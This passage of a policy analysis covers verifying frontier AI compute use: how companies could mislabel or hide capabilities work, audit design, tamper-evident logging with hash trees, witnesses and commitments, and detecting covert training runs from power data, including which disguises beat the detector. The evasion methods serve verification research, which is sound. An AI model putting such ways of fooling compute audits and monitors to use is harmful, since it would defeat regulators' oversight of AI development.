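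### Relabelling 5% of the hours

Suppose a company uses 100 million converted accelerator-hours in a fortnight, of which 20 million go to capabilities work. It relabels 5 million of those hours, 5% of its total, as safety research. The disclosed capabilities share falls from 20% to 15%, so the company appears to comply with a 15% cap while doing a third more capabilities work than it reports. The same mislabelling matters less without a cap and more under a tighter one:

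| True capabilities share | Disclosed share | Excess over the disclosed amount |
|---|---|---|
| 66% | 61% | 8% |
| 20% | 15% | 33% |
| 10% | 5% | 100% |

The descriptions of randomly chosen projects would help catch this. In the pacing example, other research and development is 11% of the total. Adding the relabelled hours raises it to 16%, so nearly a third of the category would be mislabelled. If the projects are small enough to count as separate draws, the chance that a random sample of 30 misses all the mislabelled work is below one in 50,000. If the company relabelled only half a percentage point of the total, the sample would still include some of that work about three times in four.

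However, the company writes the descriptions, and a reader may have to recognise a capabilities project from a single paragraph. The sample would presumably also miss work that the company had labelled as serving customers, since it wouldn't be listed as a research project. With 51% of computing in that category, an extra 5% would be hard to notice.

### The 6% estimate

Dean and Larsen argue that additional measures could limit the error to about 6%, even when companies are under heavy pressure to cheat. This figure is a projection, not a trial result, and its importance depends on what the 6% is a percentage of. If it means six percentage points of the company's total computing, the true share could be 21% when the company discloses 15%. The disclosed share would have to be 9% or less to guarantee that the true share was within a 15% cap. If it means 6% of the disclosed share, the true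 share would be at most about 16% when the company discloses 15%, a difference that hardly matters.

Any such limit depends on two checks that Lifland describes. Auditors must confirm that the computing they can see matches the claimed categories, and that the company has no other computing. Errors in the two checks add up. For example, a company might disclose 15 million hours of capabilities work out of 100 million. If it has also labelled 3 million hours of capabilities work as something else and hidden another 3 million from the database, its true share is 21 million out of 103 million, or 20.4%.

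The first check depends on auditors being able to judge the purpose of research as well as the researchers can. The second requires them to know about all the company's chips, including rented ones, because the database won't show a cluster that was never connected to it. Auditors also need to check idle machines. For a company with a million accelerators, each with a peak of 10¹⁵ operations per second, an idle share of 7% amounts to 23.5 million accelerator-hours a fortnight, which is enough for 3.4 × 10²⁵ FLOP at 40% utilisation.

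External computing is probably the weakest point, because a complete inventory of the company's own chips doesn't cover work it runs on other companies' chips. Auditors could look for payments to other AI companies and for training data from outside the company. A 6% limit is therefore much more plausible if all the leading companies report under the same rules, so that work one company sends to another still appears in somebody's database.

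### Disputed categories

*Practical Principles for AI Cost and Compute Accounting* (2025) calls for a standard method to settle technical questions about which activities count. Most arguments over a pacing disclosure would be about four kinds of work.

Safety research often makes models more useful as well as safer, as when a method stops a model from inventing facts. Dean and Larsen would count such mixed work as capabilities research, a rule that is hard to exploit but discourages some valuable safety research. An earlier proposal, AI Futures Project's *How to pace the US frontier*, says regulators would find safety and capabilities research very difficult to separate, because companies know more about their own research and most of it is probably a mixture. It would instead require companies to publish the code and results of their safety research, with limited exceptions. A company that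 used its safety computing for capabilities research would then pay the full cost and share the benefits with its competitors. But researchers might avoid testing their ideas on the company's best models, because publishing the results could reveal how those models work. The proposal would start with a small minimum for published safety research, such as 5% of computing, and raise it to perhaps 25% if the system worked.

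In *Safety Research and the Allocation of Frontier Compute*, the economist Gan (2026) modelled a lab that divides its computing among capability research, safety research and customers. Committing to one of the fixed shares Gan tested before anyone knows how well safety research will work has little downside, unless that research also advances capabilities. Work that advances both safety and capabilities is hard to classify, which therefore affects how well the policy works as well as how accurately companies report.

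Evaluations can serve either purpose. A company might test whether a new model would help users with weapons because a regulator demands it, or test 50 versions of a model on programming problems to choose the best training data. Both tests could use the same software and machines. A reasonable rule would count an evaluation as capabilities work if its results influence how the company trains a model. Auditors could check this by looking at what the team did with the results.

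**Internal use** of AI systems includes coding agents that might both repair billing software and design training experiments. The database links each agent to any research jobs it launches, so a company could count the agent's computing with those jobs. If an agent only advises a researcher, there may be no job to link, and an auditor would have to read the transcript.

Synthetic data generation means using a model to produce training material for another model. Dean and Larsen count it as capabilities work, even when the material comes from a customer's conversation. It is hard to find because another company could generate the data and sell it back. The AI Futures Project proposes that companies agree not to buy AI-generated data or train on customer data. According to Epoch AI's *Three issues undermining compute based AI policies*, the initial training stage made up 90% to 99% of a model's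 training compute when the EU drafted its AI Act, but developers now rely heavily on synthetic data and other later methods, so a mistake in this category matters more than it would have a few years ago.

### Early responses

Early debate has mostly been about whether a cap on research computing is the right policy. AI safety researcher Evan Hubinger would rather stop companies from using their newest models internally. In reply, *Comparing AI R&D compute caps and deployment lags* (elifland and romeo, 2026) judged a cap to be about as good or slightly better, and a combination of the two to be best if politics allowed it. Hubinger's approach would still need much of the same database, since an auditor would have to know which model each internal job used, and scheduler logs normally don't show that.

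IFP, an American think tank, has a similar proposal to move resources from risky automated research to deployment or to work on safety and resilience, so it would also depend on sorting work by purpose. In *Putting Pacing Into Practice*, Leicht (2026) complained that nobody knows what pacing means in practice, and warned that policymakers will adopt a flawed version unless someone develops a better one. Dean and Larsen's proposal is at least specific enough for a company to try.

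### Totals compared with redacted records

| Question | Audited totals | Redacted job records |
|---|---|---|
| What can outsiders learn? | The company's priorities, and when they change | Nothing, if only inspectors receive the records |
| What does the person checking see? | Code, datasets and many conversations | Sizes, times and codes for customers and machines |
| Who can find a split training run? | Only the auditor | Any inspector, if the codes stay the same |
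| Can readers check the arithmetic? | No, they have to trust the auditor | Yes, but the host still wrote the records |
| Can they test a cap on research? | Yes, if the categories are right | Poorly, because the records don't show purpose |

Totals protect customers' names better than redacted records do, but they can still reveal secrets. Competitors could infer from a sudden rise in the research share that a large training run has begun, and the project descriptions could reveal a promising idea. The auditor is also an attractive target for spies, since losing its database may expose the company's research and not just the dates and sizes in an inspector's redacted log.

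Readers can't tell from a published total whether any single training run exceeded a limit. With a million accelerators like those above and 40% utilisation, the 19% share in the pacing example comes to 9.2 × 10²⁵ FLOP in a fortnight. This could be one large run or thousands of small experiments. The company could also publish the size of its largest run, but readers would have to trust the auditor to have joined that run's pieces correctly. An auditor with the whole company's database is well placed to do this because the database should cover every site, whereas an inspector at one data center sees only the pieces that ran there.

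The two methods also suit different hosts. An AI company knows what its own jobs are for, but a cloud provider generally can't see its customers' code, so it couldn't sort their work by purpose. For a site with hundreds of customers, redacted job records are more practical. At a large AI company, an agreement could use both methods, with auditors checking the categories and inspectors receiving redacted records of the biggest jobs. A cryptographic proof might eventually show that a total matches the stored records without anyone reading them, but someone would still have to judge the purpose of each job.

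### Who could audit

Published claims are hard to check without inside access. *From Claim to Check* examined 61 claims in public documents from 12 AI developers and found that outsiders could directly verify only 21% of them from the information released. Vague wording, incomplete descriptions of methods and missing access caused most of the failures. If a company published its research share without an audit, outsiders would probably have the same trouble checking it.

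*Frontier AI Auditing* (2026) recommends that auditors use non-public information and examine the whole company, including the models it uses internally. It proposes a scale of "AI Assurance Levels" to standardise what auditors can and cannot conclude. A report on compute totals would benefit from a similar statement of what the auditors confirmed, because checking that the totals match the database is much easier than checking that the database is complete.

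The AI Futures Project proposes giving auditors from a government or a private firm about the same access as a privileged employee. Accountants know how to trace a total back to its records, but few could tell whether an experiment is likely to improve a model. AI researchers could, but many have worked for the companies or hope to. A team that included both would be better than either group alone. The project also suggests that interviews with protected whistleblowers might be enough if the government imposed harsh penalties.

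A rival government has little reason to trust an auditor whom the company chose and pays, so international agreements need another way to appoint auditors. Each government could choose them from a list both sides had approved, or a joint body could employ them. Either way, a state would have to let auditors approved by a foreign government read its leading company's research records, and it might prefer to hand over a redacted log.

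The Jerusalem Post's *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor* reports that six US companies (SpaceX, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and Anthropic) have promised to hire outside auditors by the end of December 2026. The auditors' announced task is to "monitor model safety", according to Stan (2026), in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’*. They could do that by testing models and reviewing safety procedures, without opening a workload database. The accord behind the promise is nonbinding, as Political Wire's *Trump AI Task Force Sets First Safety Control Deadlines* (2026) reports, so it gives the auditors no legal right to see workload records, though a company could choose to show them. The companies have also set January dates for control standards, which could require access to these records if the White House and the companies wanted it.

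## Protecting records from later alteration

Redacted job records and audited totals both come from a database that the host's staff can edit. Many edits are routine. For example, Slurm has a repair command that fills in an end time for jobs that the database still lists as running after they have ended. An inspector who noticed the changed row could not tell whether someone had repaired the record or disguised a training run.

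| Who | What they can change | Ordinary reason |
|---|---|---|
| Scheduler administrators | Recording settings and some details of finished jobs | Correcting bills, closing orphaned records |
| Database administrators | Any stored row | Upgrades, purges, restoring a backup |
| System administrators | The scheduler's code and the machines' clocks | Maintenance |
| Whoever exports the records | The copy that the inspector receives | Redaction |

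One of these people might act alone, perhaps to hide private use of the accelerators, or managers might order the change. Crosby and Wallach, in *Efficient Data Structures for Tamper-Evident Logging*, consider it impractical to stop people from altering digital records they hold. However, cryptography can make the alteration detectable.

### Hash chains and erased keys

In a hash chain, the host hashes each new entry together with the hash of the entry before it:

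Yⱼ = H(Yⱼ₋₁, entry j)

If someone alters entry 40, Y₄₀ changes, and so does every later value. An inspector who already holds the latest value can recompute the chain and see that the result doesn't match. But if the inspector holds no value yet, an insider can alter entry 40, recalculate everything after it and leave a consistent chain.

Schneier and Kelsey, in *Cryptographic Support for Secure Logs on Untrusted Machines*, make this harder with a secret key that changes after every entry:

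1. The logging machine and a trusted machine elsewhere share a starting key, A₀.
2. For each entry, the logging machine uses the current key to compute a tag over the chain value. Nobody can produce the tag without the key.
3. The logging machine then replaces the key with its own hash, Aⱼ₊₁ = H(Aⱼ), and erases the old one.

An intruder who takes over the machine at entry 5,000 finds only the current key. Since nobody can run the hash backwards, the intruder can't forge tags for earlier entries, a property cryptographers call forward security. The intruder can still delete those entries, but the trusted machine will notice the gap.

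Forward security protects a host from a rogue employee much better than it protects an inspector from the host. Schneier and Kelsey point out that no method can protect entries written after an attacker gains control, and a dishonest host has controlled the machine since the first entry. The host could have kept a copy of the initial secret key, A₀, and used it to derive the later keys and rewrite any entry.

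The technique may be more useful for the logs kept by each machine's operating system, which can record programs that someone starts over SSH and that the scheduler's records can miss. These logs are enormous, and if a host loses most of the entries, any gap could be innocent. In stress tests reported in *Rethinking Tamper-Evident Logging* (Zhao, Shoaib et al., 2025), existing logging systems lost between 31% and 98% of their entries. The paper's own system, Nitro, lost almost none and performed 10 to 25 times better. Nitro also encrypts its stored tags. An earlier design left them readable, so an intruder could delete the newest entries and put back an older tag that matched the rest.

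### A tree over four job records

Verifying one record in a hash chain can take a lot of data, because the inspector needs every entry between that record and the hash value they already have. Crosby and Wallach estimate that a chain might require 800 megabytes of data to verify a randomly chosen event in a log of 80 million. Their history tree, a hash tree that grows as new entries arrive, needs about 3 kilobytes.

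Real hash functions are too laborious to compute by hand, so the example below uses a toy one. It combines two numbers a and b by dividing 7a + 13b by 997 and keeping the remainder.

| Job | Accelerators | Hours | Calculation | Hash |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 512 | 40 | 7 × 512 + 13 × 40 = 4,104 | 116 |
| B | 64 | 100 | 7 × 64 + 13 × 100 = 1,748 | 751 |
| C | 1,024 | 30 | 7 × 1,024 + 13 × 30 = 7,558 | 579 |
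| D | 256 | 12 | 7 × 256 + 13 × 12 = 1,948 | 951 |

The host combines these hashes in pairs, then combines the results:

```
                297
              /     \
          605         464
         /   \       /   \
      116    751   579    951
       A      B     C      D
```

Suppose the inspector already holds the top value, 297, and asks to see job C. The host shows that record and two other numbers, 951 (job D) and 605 (jobs A and B together). The inspector then calculates:

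- Job C: 7 × 1,024 + 13 × 30 = 7,558, which leaves 579
- Jobs C and D: 7 × 579 + 13 × 951 = 16,416, which leaves 464
- Top: 7 × 605 + 13 × 464 = 10,267, which leaves 297

The answer matches, so job C is in the log that the host sealed. This check is called an inclusion proof. If the host had changed 30 hours to 20, the three results would have been 449, 551 and 431, and the last would not have matched.

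With the toy function, a cheat could easily find other numbers that lead to 297. SHA-256, a standard hash function, has about 10⁷⁷ possible results, which makes the search infeasible. In a log of 4 million jobs, like the one from Meta's research clusters, an inclusion proof needs 22 hashes of 32 bytes each, or about 700 bytes.

The tree also lets the host prove that a newer log extends an older one. Suppose four more jobs enter the log the next week, and their half of the tree has the value 118. The new top value is 622, the remainder of 7 × 297 + 13 × 118. The host sends 118, and the inspector combines it with last week's 297. A result of 622 shows that the first four records are unchanged. If the old log doesn't exactly fill half of the new tree, the host must send a few more hashes. Crosby and Wallach's proofs of this kind took 1,200 to 2,500 bytes for versions up to two million events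 apart.

Their prototype, running on one core of an old desktop processor, added 1,750 events a second when it signed the top value after each one, or 10,500 if other hardware did the signing. The busy cluster in *BootSeer* runs 28,000 jobs a week. With a start entry and an end entry for each job, it would produce about one entry every 11 seconds, so speed is no obstacle. The prototype's hash function, SHA-1, is out of date because researchers have since found different files with the same SHA-1 hash.

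### Sending each value as the log grows

These proofs work only if the inspector already holds the top values. If the host supplied them all on the day of the visit, it could invent a log and compute matching values. Even the old prototype could build a log of 4 million entries in under 40 minutes.

The host should therefore send each top value as soon as it exists, perhaps every hour. Eighteen months of hourly values would take up less than half a megabyte. The host can alter recent records undetected until it sends the next value, so a shorter interval is better.

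The host should also log each job once when it starts and again when it ends. If it logged Lindqvist's hypothetical 54-day run only at the end, it would have nearly eight weeks to decide how to describe the run. Repairs should be new entries that refer to the old ones, which would make Slurm's routine corrections visible and harmless.

Public logs usually show the number of entries along with the top value, and a host may not want to reveal how many jobs it runs. To hide that number, the host could build a small tree for each hour's records and enter only that tree's top value in the main log. The main log would then grow by one entry an hour, regardless of how many jobs the host ran.

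Some cloud services already seal their logs this way. Amazon's CloudTrail, which records activity in customers' accounts, produces digests that users can check later. *Agent Flight Recorder* (2026) objects that users must trust Amazon as the operator, so the digests don't help if the operator is a party to a dispute. The operator is always a party in an AI inspection.

Inspectors who check only a sample of records should choose that sample after the host has sealed the log. *Zero knowledge verification for frontier AI training is possible*, by Peigné-Lefebvre, Nguyen and Wang, proposes this order for checking training runs. An auditor signs the end of the developer's hash chain before anyone reveals the random seed that determines which steps to check.

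Someone also has to check the log. According to Crosby and Wallach, a host that knows nobody will audit a value can tamper freely with the entries it covers. Transparency.dev's *Trust your data with a tamper-evident log*, a guide from a community that promotes such logs, says people often put everything in the log and stop there.

### Witnesses against a second version

A host could keep two logs, one for foreign inspectors and one for its own government, and send each a consistent series of top values. Neither would notice unless they compared the values they received. In *Merkle²*, a log system by Hu, Hooshmand and colleagues, auditors routinely make this comparison. The server signs one top value per period, so two different signed values for the same period are proof of cheating.

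Witnesses make the comparison systematic. A witness is an outside party that sees only hashes, not job records, and signs a new top value only after checking that the new log extends the last version it signed. *Keeping Authorities “Honest or Bust” with Decentralized Witness Cosigning* (Syta, Tamas and colleagues, 2015) proposed having a large and diverse group sign every statement from an important authority. A developer explained on the mailing list of Sigsum, a transparency-log project, that one signature is not enough because it shows only that nobody has presented a second version to that witness. Under the *tlog cosignature* specification, users therefore check for signatures from a set number of witnesses.

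The right number of signatures to require depends on how many witnesses might help the host cheat. Suppose the United States and China each run two witnesses and a neutral country runs a fifth, and an American host persuades both American witnesses to sign two versions. The host can then get four signatures from the American witnesses and one from each of the other three, for a total of seven. That is enough for both versions if each needs three signatures, but not if each needs four. However, requiring four would let either government block an honest host by withdrawing its two witnesses.

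Simpler methods can make a value hard to deny. The timestamping company Surety publishes one in a newspaper every week, according to Crosby and Wallach. Schneier and Kelsey suggest that machines record each other's chain values in their own logs. If two rival cloud companies did the same, neither could alter its past records without the other's help.

### Standards and software in 2026

The basic technology is mature. Certificate Transparency, a system of public logs that helps browsers detect fraudulent website certificates, had recorded over 12 billion certificates by March 2021, according to Hu, Hooshmand and colleagues.

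The Internet Engineering Task Force (IETF) published more general standards in June 2026. *An Architecture for Trustworthy and Transparent Digital Supply Chains* (Birkholz, Delignat-Lavaud and colleagues, 2026) requires that nobody can change, delete or reorder entries and that everyone with access sees the same sequence. An organisation with sensitive data can register only a hash of it. The standard is about software supply chains, but its design also suits other kinds of statements. *CBOR Object Signing and Encryption (COSE) Receipts* (Steele, Birkholz and colleagues, 2026) defines a common format for the proofs, so an inspector could check logs from different hosts with one program. The IETF's *Supply Chain Integrity, Transparency, and Trust (scitt)* page listed a companion specification for the software interfaces as awaiting publication.

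Two individual proposals from August 2026 come closer to what an inspection needs, though neither is a standard. *Verifiable Telemetry Ledgers* (El Khatabi, 2026) describes sealed telemetry records with three levels of disclosure. An Internet-Draft (IETF, 2026) describes a log that its operator keeps while outside witnesses hold the top values.

Public witness services are less mature. In April 2026 Transparency.dev listed test witnesses as running but was still preparing one for production use. Geomys' *The Navigli Staging Witness* warns users of the test service to expect bugs. Governments would probably want to run their own witnesses anyway, and the software is open source.

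### Sealing each field separately

A tree over whole records has an awkward consequence for redaction, because the host has to reveal all of job C to prove any of it. To avoid this, the host can commit to each field separately. It draws a long random number called a salt for every field and calculates:

commitment = H(salt, field name, value)

Without the salt, a reader could guess the value, as with an unkeyed pseudonym. The whole procedure has five steps:

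1. When the host writes an entry, it commits to every field.
2. It hashes the field commitments together, and the result takes the record's place at the bottom of the tree.
3. It sends the tree's top value to the inspector and the witnesses.
4. At the inspection, it reveals the value and salt of each permitted field, and only the commitment for the others.
5. The inspector recomputes the commitments for the revealed fields, combines them with the rest and works upwards to the sealed top value.

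Part of Lindqvist's record might look like this:

| Field | Sealed value | What the inspector receives |
|---|---|---|
| Customer | Pellworth Robotics | Commitment only |
| Customer code | C-417 | Value and salt |
| Job name | base-model-3-pretrain | Commitment only |
| Accelerators | 16,384 | Value and salt |
| Exact submission time | 1 March, 17:40 | Commitment only |
| Rounded submission time | 1 March, 18:00 | Value and salt |

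The host has to seal the redacted values along with the originals. Otherwise it could wait until the inspection and then split Pellworth's jobs among several codes. Even with both sealed, the inspector can't see that C-417 stands for Pellworth, or that it does so in every record. The host could open the original and redacted fields under supervision for a small random sample of jobs.

Hosts need to store salts carefully, because they can't open a field without its salt. An agreement should treat a lost salt like a missing record. Otherwise, hosts could deliberately discard the salts for fields they don't want to reveal. When the retention period ends, the host can delete the secret values and their salts. The remaining commitments reveal nothing about the deleted values, and the inspector can still verify the rest of the log.

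### Redactable signatures and digital credentials

A redactable signature remains valid after someone removes parts of the signed document. In the simplest design, the signer signs the root of a hash tree built from the document's salted fields. Some schemes also let the signer mark parts that nobody may remove, such as the accelerator count.

A redactable signature adds little to the commitments the host has already sent if the host both signs and redacts the log. It is more useful when someone else signs. For example, a sealed power meter could sign readings that include the rack number, and the host could remove that number before handing over the readings. Customers' signatures on statements of their own usage would be stronger evidence, but an inspector would need a customer's public key to check a signature, and the key could identify the customer.

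Digital identity documents use similar methods. In SD-JWT, an IETF format, the issuer signs salted hashes of details such as a name and a date of birth, and the holder later reveals only the details a shop needs. The international standard for mobile driving licences works in much the same way. BBS signatures also produce a fresh proof each time, so two shops can't tell that they saw the same document. That feature is of little use to an inspector, because the inspector wants to link one customer's jobs.

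The software for these formats would save work, but the comparison with a driving licence can mislead. A licence is convincing because a government checked the details before signing them, whereas a host signs an account of its own activity.

### Proving totals and complete lists

Crosby and Wallach also store a summary in each branch of the tree. The summary is calculated from the entries below that branch, and the hashes cover it too. For example, a branch in a bank's log might store the largest transaction below it, and a branch in a scheduler log could store the largest job.

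In the four-job tree, the branch over A and B would carry 512 accelerators and the branch over C and D would carry 1,024. An inspector who asked for every job on 1,000 accelerators or more would receive job C, and could see from the summaries that the host had left nothing out. This would suit the recommended redaction schedule, which merges jobs on fewer than 256 accelerators into weekly totals, because the inspector could confirm that the merged group contained no larger jobs.

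The same summaries can show that a purge removed only permitted entries. When Crosby and Wallach deleted 98% of the events in a test log, the logger could still prove that it had kept every event from one chosen machine.

Their method also allows sums, but these reveal too much. If each branch carried its accelerator-hours, the top would show the correct total of 60,672, but a proof for job C would also reveal that job D used 3,072 accelerator-hours and that A and B used 26,880 between them.

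Pedersen commitments avoid this leak because anyone can add them up without opening them. To commit to a number x, the host picks a random number r and calculates:

C = gˣ × hʳ, keeping the remainder after division by p

The numbers g, h and p are public. Multiplying two commitments adds the hidden numbers, because gˣ × gʸ = gˣ⁺ʸ. Here are three jobs with toy values of g = 2, h = 3 and p = 47:

| Job | Accelerator-hours (thousands), x | Random number, r | Calculation | Commitment |
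|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3 | 6 | 2³ × 3⁶ = 5,832 | 4 |
| 2 | 5 | 2 | 2⁵ × 3² = 288 | 6 |
| 3 | 4 | 9 | 2⁴ × 3⁹ = 314,928 | 28 |

The inspector sees only the commitments, 4, 6 and 28, and multiplies them. The product is 672, which leaves a remainder of 14 when divided by 47. The host then states that the total is 12 thousand accelerator-hours and that the random numbers add up to 17. The inspector calculates 2¹² × 3¹⁷, which also leaves a remainder of 14, and accepts the total without learning the size of any job.

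Real systems use numbers hundreds of digits long, or an equivalent based on elliptic curves. They also use values of g and h whose relationship nobody knows. In the toy example, 3¹⁷ leaves a remainder of 2, and a host that knew this could open a commitment to any number it liked.

### Range proofs

A dishonest host could add an invented job of −4 thousand accelerator-hours, which would lower the proved total from 12 thousand to 8 thousand. The host therefore also has to prove that each hidden number lies within a sensible range, without revealing the number.

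One way is to write the number in binary. Job 2's figure of 5 is 101, so the host commits separately to 1, 0 and 1. It then proves that each commitment hides either 0 or 1, and that the hidden digits, multiplied by 4, 2 and 1 and added together, equal the number in the original commitment. A number with three binary digits must be between 0 and 7, which rules out −4. Newer methods produce much smaller proofs. Bulletproofs, which some cryptocurrencies use, can prove that a number lies between 0 and about 1.8 × 10¹⁹ with a proof of roughly 700 bytes.

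The host can also use a range proof to show that a limit minus a customer's total is not negative, so the inspector learns only that the customer stayed within the limit. Another range proof could show that a hidden submission time is within 30 minutes of the rounded one, which would let the inspector check the rounding without opening a sample.

### When customers would check

Cryptocurrency exchanges use similar tools for proofs of liabilities. An exchange that wants to look solvent has a reason to understate what it owes. The exchange commits to every customer's balance, proves the total, and gives each customer a proof that the total includes their balance. If it leaves out 100 customers and each has a 5% chance of checking, the chance that nobody notices is 0.6%.

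A data center could give its customers the same kind of proof for their accelerator-hours, but it would work less well. An exchange's customers check because they could lose money, whereas a company loses nothing if its training run is missing from the log, and benefits if the run was illegal. To hide one large run, a host has to leave out only one customer, who may well be helping to hide it. If the host is training its own model, there is no customer to check.

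At a site with a known number of accelerators, a run missing from the log leaves a gap, which a host might fill by adding hours to the accounts of other customers who never used them. Customers who were close to a compute limit, or worried about attracting inspectors, would have reason to object. No one would object if the host assigned the hours to invented customers, so someone, perhaps a joint secretariat, would still have to confirm that the customers exist.

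### False and missing records

If a host enters a false record on time, it will pass every check above. Birkholz and colleagues state that registering a statement proves only who made it, and that an organisation can register some of its statements and hold back others. Witnesses don't help either. Transparency.dev's *can i get a witness network* explains that they ensure everyone sees the same log, but other people have to judge whether its contents are legitimate.

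Peigné-Lefebvre and colleagues likewise conclude that, without independent observation of the computing itself, a developer could fabricate consistent commitments for training work that never happened. Their design therefore adds taps on the network cables. Logs kept on the chips might serve a similar purpose.

Sealing records promptly makes lying harder, because a host that seals every hour must decide on any false entries within that hour, before it knows which power readings or invoices an inspector will later compare them with. But the seal shows only that the records haven't changed since they were sealed, and if a job was never logged, there is no record of it to verify.

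## Checking whether the records were true when written

A host can seal a false entry as easily as a true one. To tell them apart, inspectors need evidence that the host didn't produce, such as a count of the chips, readings from their own power meters or a recording of network traffic. They can use some of this evidence to check the log as a whole, by seeing whether the jobs add up to the site's capacity, and the rest to check single entries, such as a claim that a rack of machines was idle one night.

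### Balancing the hours

In compute accounting, as Scher and Thiergart describe it, inspectors verify the host's registry of chip activity, and the host then shows that too few chip-hours remain for a violation.

Nuclear inspectors have done similar sums for decades. The operator of a nuclear plant adds the material it received to what it held at the start of a period, subtracts what it sent away, and compares the result with what it holds at the end. Inspectors call the difference "material unaccounted for". It is rarely zero, because nobody can perfectly measure plutonium dissolved in acid or stuck inside pipes, so the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) compares it with the expected measurement error. At a very large plant, that error can exceed the amount of plutonium needed for a bomb. If a plant handled 8 tonnes a year and could measure it only to within 1%, the error could be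 80 kilograms, and the IAEA treats 8 kilograms as roughly enough for a bomb.

The invented account below is for a data center with 100,000 accelerators over a 30-day month. The last column assumes a peak of 10¹⁵ operations per second and 40% utilisation.

| Entry | Accelerator-hours (millions) | Computing it could hold (FLOP) |
|---|---|---|
| Capacity | 72.00 | 1.0 × 10²⁶ |
| Logged to jobs | 65.50 | 9.4 × 10²⁵ |
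| Idle | 4.00 | 5.8 × 10²⁴ |
| Out of service | 1.78 | 2.6 × 10²⁴ |
| Unexplained | 0.72 | 1.0 × 10²⁴ |

The unexplained hours are 1% of capacity, equal to 1,000 accelerators running all month. The cause is probably mundane, such as a lost batch of records. But if the same gap appeared every month and all of it went to one hidden training run, the run would pass 10²⁵ FLOP in ten months and reach 10²⁶ in about eight years. An inspector could therefore tolerate a 1% gap at this site under a limit of 10²⁶ FLOP, but not under a limit of 10²⁵. At a site with a million accelerators, a 1% gap would amount to 10²⁵ FLOP every month, so larger sites need more accurate accounts, just as larger plutonium plants do.

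The idle and out-of-service entries deserve at least as much suspicion as the gap. Together they cover eight times as many hours as the gap, and so far the inspector has only the host's claim that they are accurate.

Unlike plutonium, accelerator-hours can't be measured after the fact. An inspector who arrives in May can count the accelerators to confirm capacity, but can't measure whether a machine was idle in March. That requires an instrument that was recording in March, preferably one the host could not alter.

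### A balanced account with a false label

Suppose the log attributes 11.8 million of the 65.5 million accelerator-hours to a chatbot service that held 16,384 accelerators all month. If those accelerators were actually training a model, they performed about 1.7 × 10²⁵ FLOP, but every number in the account would be the same. The balance can therefore reveal missing hours, but not a false description of hours that the host has logged.

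A host could also log more hours for a job than the job needed and use the difference for something else. Baker and colleagues suggest three ways to do compute accounting with outside sensors, and one of them addresses this problem by working out how long the declared work should have taken:

accelerator-hours explained = declared operations ÷ (peak operations per hour × best realistic utilisation)

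Lindqvist's invented job used 21.2 million accelerator-hours. Suppose Pellworth Robotics can show that the training took 2.0 × 10²⁵ operations, and that a well-run job of this kind reaches 40% utilisation. The training then accounts for only 13.9 million hours, leaving 7.3 million unexplained. Either Pellworth's software was slow, with a utilisation of about 26%, or the accelerators also did other work.

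An honest host with slow software could therefore look guilty. Baker and colleagues note that utilisation can range from below 1% to around 90%, depending on the work, the hardware and the software. They suggest that inspectors could help the host's engineers speed up their programs, perhaps with compensation. The method also requires the inspector to verify the declared number of operations, which a redacted log doesn't contain. A host might inflate that number by declaring computations that served no purpose, which Baker and colleagues consider harder to counter than other kinds of inflation, such as declaring the same work twice.

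Their other two methods rely more on physical measurements. One estimates the total number of operations from readings such as power draw, and the other checks whether the pattern of those readings fits the declared work.

### Estimating computing from electricity

Every operation uses energy, so the electricity a site used in a month should limit how much computing it could have done. *Can Power Draw Constrain Covert Compute?* (Kimpson, Baker and Graham, 2026) works out how tight this limit is, using measurements of NVIDIA's A100 chip.

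A power meter measures only total energy, which is a loose guide to how many operations ran because the energy per operation varies so much. In tests, the most energy-intensive operations used 19.5 picojoules (trillionths of a joule) each and the least used 0.786, a 25-fold difference. Most of that difference came from the number format, since 32-bit arithmetic uses far more energy than 8-bit arithmetic. The values being multiplied also changed the energy by a factor of nearly two.

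Kimpson and colleagues calculate β, the largest amount of hidden computing that a meter reading can't rule out. They express it as a fraction of everything the machine could have done in the declared number format. It is the smaller of two quantities:

energy limit = h × (r₁ − r₂) ÷ r₃ + b

time limit = (1 − h) × γ

h is the share of the machine's capacity that the declared work takes up. Each declared operation might need anywhere from r₂ to r₁ in energy, and a hidden operation needs at least r₃. The term b allows for uncertainty about the power an idle machine draws, and γ is how many times faster the hidden work's number format runs. The energy limit is high when the inspector can't tell how much electricity the declared work needed, and the time limit is high when that work leaves the machine free for long periods.

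For declared 16-bit work and hidden 8-bit work on an A100, r₁ is 2.19 picojoules, r₂ is 1.10, r₃ is 0.51, b is about 0.26 and γ is 2. The worst case for the inspector is h = 0.42, where both limits come to about 1.16. At that point, the meter can't rule out hidden computing that exceeds the machine's entire declared capacity.

This figure assumes that every uncertain quantity favours the host at once, which may be impossible in practice. Kimpson and colleagues constructed a work schedule that could still hide at least 0.41 of capacity. β falls to 0.059 in the most restrictive case they considered, where the inspector can also re-run the declared work under observed operating conditions.

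Even a hidden share of 0.059 is a lot of computation at a large site. The 100,000 accelerators in the invented account could perform 2.6 × 10²⁶ operations in a month at full speed. If the A100 result applied to them, the hidden share could reach 1.5 × 10²⁵ operations, about fifteen times what the unexplained 1% could hold. Energy totals are therefore a poor way to confirm the balance.

### Finding the rhythm of training

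The timing of power use is more informative than the total. When thousands of accelerators train one model, they repeat a synchronized cycle of computing and exchanging results, usually about once a second. Power use drops by roughly 30% during each exchange, so the site's total power use rises and falls regularly. Inference doesn't produce this pattern when requests arrive and finish at different times.

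Kimpson, Baker and Graham (2026), in *Detecting AI Training in Datacentre Power*, designed a detector for this beat. It has to cope with drift, because overheated or faulty chips slow the whole run and change its rhythm. A simple test that looks for one steady frequency detected 98% of simulated runs without drift but only 59% with a little of it. The new detector works in four steps:

1. Record the site's power for five minutes and divide the recording into overlapping 16-second pieces.
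2. Measure how strongly each frequency stands out in each piece.
3. Find the path through the pieces that follows the strongest frequencies without jumping far between one piece and the next.
4. Report training if the path's average score passes a threshold.

On simulated power data, the detector found at least 96% of undisguised training runs, with a false-alarm rate of 1% per five-minute window. It needs a meter that takes at least two readings a second and averages each over half a second or less. With one reading a second, detection fell to 33%. A billing meter read once an hour would therefore be useless, but meters that meet these requirements are not unusual.

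Kimpson and colleagues then tested eight ways to disguise training. Only one, which made extreme changes in the amount of work between one model update and the next, hid a large share of windows. Its strongest form hid 73% of five-minute windows. A test that combined the windows over a whole day still caught 87% of these runs, with a false-alarm rate of about 0.1% per run. Observing the runs for longer would probably not catch the rest, because the evidence did not build up over time in 25 of the 200 simulated runs.

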